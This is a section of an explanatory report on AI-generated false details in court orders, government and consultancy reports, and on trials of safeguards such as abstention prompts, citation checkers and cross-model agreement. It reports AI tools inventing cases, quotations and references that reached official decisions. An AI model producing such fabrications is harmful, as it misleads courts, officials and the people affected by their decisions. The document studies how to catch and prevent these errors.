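A wrong reference has a more direct effect in a court order, because the order is the decision. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a woman asked the court to reopen the case because she had not received proper notice. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two cases that did not exist. Her former husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, a common practice in American courts, and the judge signed it.

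The woman pointed out the invented cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer did not explain them and cited more bogus cases in reply. In June 2025, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated the order, sent the case back to the trial court and fined the lawyer $2,500. The judges suspected generative AI because of the pattern of errors, but the lawyer had not admitted using it.

The lawyer who drafted the order, the trial judge and the judge's staff could all have looked up the two cases. The order cites the invented cases as part of its legal basis, so the link between error and decision is much clearer than in Birmingham. Still, the trial judge might have refused the request on the basis of real cases. By vacating the order, the appeal court established that the refusal lacked proper support, but it did not find that the woman should have won.

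Errors can also begin in a judge's own office. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out mistakes. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had allowed a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix to continue. His opinion contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of real cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the law.

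Wingate at first called the mistakes clerical errors. The cause became public in October, after Senator Charles Grassley asked both judges for an explanation. Neals replied that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, and Wingate replied that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said their offices had released the documents before the usual review.

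Wingate replaced the faulty order with a corrected one that also blocked the law. This suggests the errors did not determine the result, although the same judge made both decisions and might have been reluctant to reverse himself.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Each case shows one way that a false detail can reach an official document. Like the database of court decisions, the cases don't show how often this happens, because the public hears only about errors that someone found and could prove. Newfoundland and Labrador's report was online for about six months before journalists exposed its false references.

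Errors are more likely to be discovered when they are invented references or events, which a search can expose, or when they support a controversial decision, because opponents have a reason to check the evidence. A wrong discount rate in an uncontroversial budget could change a decision without anyone finding out. Known cases may therefore exaggerate the share of errors that are inventions, and we can't tell from them whether the hidden errors do more or less harm.

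Two faulty reports don't show that Deloitte is less careful than its competitors, since nobody knows how many reports each firm has written with AI.

The cases show that the first explanation of an error can be unreliable. The police blamed social media, the White House blamed formatting and Wingate blamed clerical mistakes. Only persistent questions from inspectors and a senator revealed the use of AI tools in Birmingham and Mississippi. A database that includes only admitted or obvious AI use will miss such cases unless someone keeps asking.

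### What remained after correction

Most of the conclusions survived, but usually because their own authors decided that they should:

| Document | What happened to its conclusion | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Police report on Maccabi fans | The ban stayed in place; the main errors became public only after the match | The safety group, relying on the false report |
| Deloitte report for Australia | Findings and recommendations unchanged | Deloitte |
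| Deloitte report for Newfoundland and Labrador | Recommendations unchanged | Deloitte |
| US report on children's health | Substance unchanged | The health department |
| Mississippi court order | Corrected order with the same effect | The same judge |
| New Jersey court opinion | Withdrawn | The same judge |
| Georgia court order | Vacated and sent back | A higher court |

The errors in this table may have been unimportant because people had other good reasons for their conclusions, or the conclusions may have survived because nobody independent tested them again. A higher authority reviewed only the Georgia order, which did not survive, but one case can't show that independent reviewers would have rejected the others.

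A fair test would give the corrected evidence to people who had not seen the original conclusion and ask them to decide. The safety group's review on 24 October partly resembled this, but its members knew what they had advised before, and the evidence they received was less accurate than the briefing they had heard eight days earlier.

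## Trials of ways to prevent or catch wrong details

A simple look-up would have exposed the invented papers in Deloitte's reports and the invented football match. Other safeguards act before the model finishes its answer. Researchers have tested many safeguards of both kinds, and even those that work leave some errors.

### Sources and code

A model that can search relies less on its memory, but it may still misreport what it finds. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote bibliography entries for 931 real papers from each one's title and first author. All three could search the web and did so for 97.4% of the entries. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field.

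The models got 92.7% of fields right for highly cited papers, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. They may have filled in the highly cited papers from memory, or new papers may be harder to find. More searching did not guarantee better results. GPT-5 typically consulted 50 sources per entry and Gemini eight, but Gemini got more fields right (88.9% against 81.4%).

Supplying the documents directly doesn't remove the problem either. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user provides. Although it had a small set of relevant briefs, 66% of its answers had problems, which included incompleteness and long-windedness as well as false references. Das and colleagues found that the errors left after retrieval are mostly isolated claims, so a reader who checks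 only one or two statements in an answer will often miss them.

For arithmetic, the model can write a short program and have a computer run it. If the program is correct, this prevents slips in long sums, but it doesn't catch wrong inputs, such as a wrong discount rate. The model can also put a correct result in the wrong sentence. The AI research agents in *Beyond fabrication* ran their experiments in code, and people then checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the agents' papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agents' files but came from a different experiment, measure or run.

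### Prompting a model to abstain

When a model can't find the answer in its memory or by searching, the safest output is "I don't know". In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that encourages this response without retraining the model. They told the model to state its confidence and said it would score 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. The prompt also included five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence.

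They tried it on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts. Multiplying their published rates gives these results for GPT-5 mini:

| Method | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 45 | 52 | 3 |
| Told to say "I don't know" when uncertain | 23 | 6 | 71 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 44 |
| Only the answers with the highest stated confidence | 38 | 18 | 44 |

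I-CALM prevented 32 wrong answers but also nine right ones. Among the answers the model still gave, the share of wrong ones fell from 53% to 36%.

The last row shows a simpler method, in which a program keeps the answers with the highest stated confidence and discards the rest. It worked slightly better than I-CALM for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM targeted abstentions 28.7% better on average than the best such method, but most of that average comes from a 78% improvement for Llama-3-8B, a small, old model. I-CALM did 16% better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8% worse for GPT-5 mini.

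The models did not follow the announced scores closely. With these scores, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 70% sure, but GPT-5 mini's answers were right 64.5% of the time. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. A model that maximised its score would answer only if it was more than 99% sure, yet the share of wrong answers barely changed (41.8% and 42.5%). Raising the reward for abstaining had a much larger effect.

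Developers can also train models to abstain. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini and made far fewer errors, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this training. I-CALM is a better controlled experiment, but it covers only short questions with one right answer. In a long report, a model would have to abstain on a single date or figure and still write the rest.

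### Detecting uncertainty

A detector can estimate which answers are doubtful without leaving that decision to the model. One common method uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. Zong and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B by keeping only the 44.7% of answers with the highest probabilities. Of those, 60.5% were wrong, compared with 68.3% when the model answered nearly everything. The error rate was 57.1% when answers were selected by stated confidence and 51.5% with I-CALM.

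Naser trained a program to recognise fabricated references from their wording alone. It classified 79% correctly, compared with 58% if it had called every reference real. References that failed the database check tended to have fewer authors and rarely included "et al.". However, the check had also rejected many real papers, so the program partly learned to repeat the check's mistakes. Such a detector can help people decide which references to look up first, but it can't replace looking them up.

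### Looking up and repairing references

Programs that look up references in databases can catch nearly all the bad ones, but they also flag many good ones. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* compares five such programs on 104 references from three documents. People had already checked each reference and found that 33 were invented or had other problems, such as a wrong identifier.

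| Program | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

HalRef flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart in this test. It is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences, which may explain the result. RefChecker missed only one problem reference, but more than half of its flags were false alarms.

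False alarms become a bigger problem when fakes are rare. If 10 of 1,000 references are bad and RefChecker performs as it did here, it will catch nearly all of them but also flag about 500 sound ones. The actual numbers could be quite different, since 26 of the 33 problem references came from a single document.

The programs misread PDFs, and no database covers every publication. Zhao and colleagues had both problems too. When a look-up fails, the citation may still be real, so it is worth searching for by hand.

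A program can also correct a bibliography entry. In the bibliography study, the models first wrote entries with web search. A tool called clibib then fetched the publisher's record for each paper, and the models compared the two field by field. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. When GPT-5 and Claude instead searched, consulted clibib and wrote the entry in one process, that figure was 4.8%.

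The repair works best on entries with one or two wrong fields, 57.9% of which became fully correct. Of the 14 entries that described a different paper, only two became fully correct.

The 78.3% is probably higher than ordinary use would produce. In the two-step version, clibib received the paper's web address, identifier or title from the test data, so it usually started with the right paper. The researchers had also used clibib to compile many of the correct answers. In the one-process version, where the models had to find the identifier themselves, GPT-5 got 69.2% of entries fully correct, up from 46.1% without clibib, and Claude got 70.4%, up from 53.0%.

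### When models agree on a reference

Comparing several answers can filter references without a database. In Naser's audit, the more often a title appeared, the more likely it was to match a real work:

| How often the title appeared | Share that matched a real work |
|---|---|
| Named by one model | 16.5% |
| Named by two models | 87.4% |
| Named by three or more models | 95.6% |
| Given by one model in one of three attempts | 28.6% |
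| Given by one model in two or three attempts | 88.9% |

This works because so many titles are possible that two models seldom invent the same one. Real papers tend to recur across models because they are in many models' training data.

The filter also discards real references. Most of the references that failed Naser's check narrowly missed the threshold and were probably real, so the share of real references among titles named only once is probably higher than 16.5%. The works that pass are likely to be famous, which makes the filter a poor way to find new or obscure research. The high figures may be inflated if they include works that the models chose from Naser's lists of real papers.

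Repetition is a much weaker sign of truth when there are few possible answers. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed models' answers to difficult four-option science questions, each asked 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, but in 48% of those cases the answer was wrong. With only three wrong options, a model can easily repeat the same mistake. Repetition was a better guide on mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers, though still far from reliable. GPT-4.1 is an old model, so newer ones may be wrong less often, but consistency alone can't show that they are right.

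### Why models share mistakes

The Condorcet jury theorem supports majority voting between two options, as Karge (2026) explains in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer. Three independent models that are each right 90% of the time would produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still be right 90% of the time.

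Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much protection a second model gives. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept only 0.5%, and comparing them exposes nine in ten of the better model's errors. If the weaker model accepts every false claim that the better one does, both accept 5% and the comparison exposes nothing. In general, the share of false claims that both accept is

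p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the written answers of different models. In the example, that would make both models accept about 2.1% of false claims, and the comparison would expose 57% of the better model's errors instead of 90%.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little, and the accuracy of the second model usually matters more. In one version of the test, which used probes to read the models' internal values, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26 against 0.36). Both models in these mixed pairs still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs.

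A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

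Better models may not solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to expose some of the errors that two models share. They asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Depending on the test, the method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It can't reveal the rest, where both models consistently accept the false claim and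 reject the true one.

### Does the source support the claim?

A database can settle whether most works exist, but deciding whether a work supports a claim requires someone to read and interpret both, and careful readers can disagree. When Liu and colleagues had pairs of people independently sort distorted citations into categories, agreement beyond chance was 0.76 in one set and 0.63 in another, where 1 is perfect.

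AI checkers can help find faulty claims, but they often disagree with human annotators about the exact verdict. *GANDR* (2026) compares an AI checker of legal claims with two annotators trained in law. The checker caught 88% of the claims that the annotators considered faulty, and 80% of its flags were right. When choosing among four verdicts, it matched the annotators only 45.8% of the time.

The 88% is probably too high for ordinary answers. The sample contained equal numbers of claims for each of the checker's verdicts, so the checker had approved only about a quarter of them. The published rates imply that the annotators found fault with roughly a third of the approved claims. In a good answer, the checker would approve most claims, so it could miss many more faulty ones.

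Automatic checkers can agree on most citations but disagree about which ones are wrong. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ran three checkers on 300 citations. Two of them, AttrScore and GPT-4o, agreed on 92% of the citations, mostly because both approved nearly everything. AttrScore flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only five were flagged by both.

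A number can also appear in a source but describe something else. *Beyond fabrication* tests a stricter program that also compares the words around a number with the labels in the agents' result files. People could trace 78 of the 85 claims it approved to the right source. But it approved only 23% of the claims it examined, and most of the rest were traceable too. An AI checker approved more of the sound claims, but also about three times as many misattributed numbers.

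### Rules, warnings and screening

Courts and publishers can require people to do this checking. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in late May 2026 to require that filings include a verification that the legal authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. A signature shows who is responsible, but a lawyer can sign without checking. Researchers could measure the rule's effect by auditing random filings from before and after the change, in Florida and in a state without such a rule.

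To stop invented cases from spreading, the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis put warnings on decisions that discuss them and try to remove links from the false citations. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata v. Avianca* at least 265 times, but only one had cited *Varghese*, an invented case discussed in *Mata*, and it did so in a decision about a lawyer's misconduct. This is encouraging, but *Mata* is so notorious that judges might have avoided the fake case without the databases' help.

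Warnings can also help readers while they use an answer, as they did in the trial of doctors who received partly faulty advice from ChatGPT-5.1. But readers still have to know or find out which part is wrong.

The best evidence for screening comes from ACL, the language-technology conference. ACL requires authors to verify every citation, and it rejected submissions in which reviewers had found non-existent references. Final checks in 2026 still found more than 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent work. Screening therefore caught errors that the requirement and peer review had not prevented, but the count doesn't show how many it missed.

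EMNLP, a related conference, went further in 2026. According to GPTZero, which supplies the software, a program checks every reference in every submission and senior members of the programme committee verify the flags. A paper with an unverifiable reference may be rejected, and its authors may be unable to submit again that year or the next. The human check is essential because such programs often flagged sound references in the five-program test.

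The preprint server arXiv now suspends authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). This high standard protects authors whose real references fail to match. It probably also misses many corrupted references, because a person could have made the same mistakes. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that it may be impossible to enforce at scale. Zhao's count ends in August 2025, before the ban, so repeating it would be a good way to test whether the ban works.

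### When a check pays

A check is worth making when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

probability of an error × loss if it gets through × chance of catching it > cost of the check

Suppose a figure has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error would cost €5,000, and a check catches 90% of errors. The check prevents an expected loss of 2% × €5,000 × 90% = €90, so it is worthwhile if it costs €15. It would cost more than it saves if the chance of an error fell below about 0.33%, or if an error cost less than about €833.

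The cost of a checking program includes the time people spend clearing false alarms. If a program checks each reference for almost nothing but flags half of all sound ones, that time is the main expense.

Checking a sample is cheaper but can give false reassurance. Suppose 3 of a report's 60 references are invented and a reviewer checks 10 at random. The chance that all ten are real is

(50 × 49 × 48) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 57%

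The reviewer is therefore more likely than not to find nothing wrong. The reviewer would need to check 38 references to have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. A reviewer who finds one has reason to check all the others, because errors tend to cluster.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

The answer depends on how much of the saving came from skipping work that still needs doing. Suppose a person needs ten hours to write a report with 60 references, six of them spent reading the sources. A chatbot drafts a similar report in one hour. The person then has several options:

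| What the person checks | Total time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| That all 60 works exist, at two minutes each | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Existence, plus support for the ten claims that matter most, at six minutes each | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| Existence and support for all 60 | 9 hours | 1 hour |

These times are invented, and correcting the errors would add to them. But they show why looking up references rarely uses up all the time saved, while checking every claim against its source can use up most of it. Checking claims means reading the sources, which the person who wrote the report by hand had already done.

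Surveys give only a rough idea of what happens in practice. For just over half of their examples, participants in the study by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues said that evaluating the work took less effort with AI, but nobody timed them or checked the results. People in the car-choice experiment finished faster with the AI tool, but those who got a wrong cargo figure never questioned it. A fair comparison would have people write the same report with and without AI, hold both groups to the same standard of accuracy, and include the time spent on checks and corrections.
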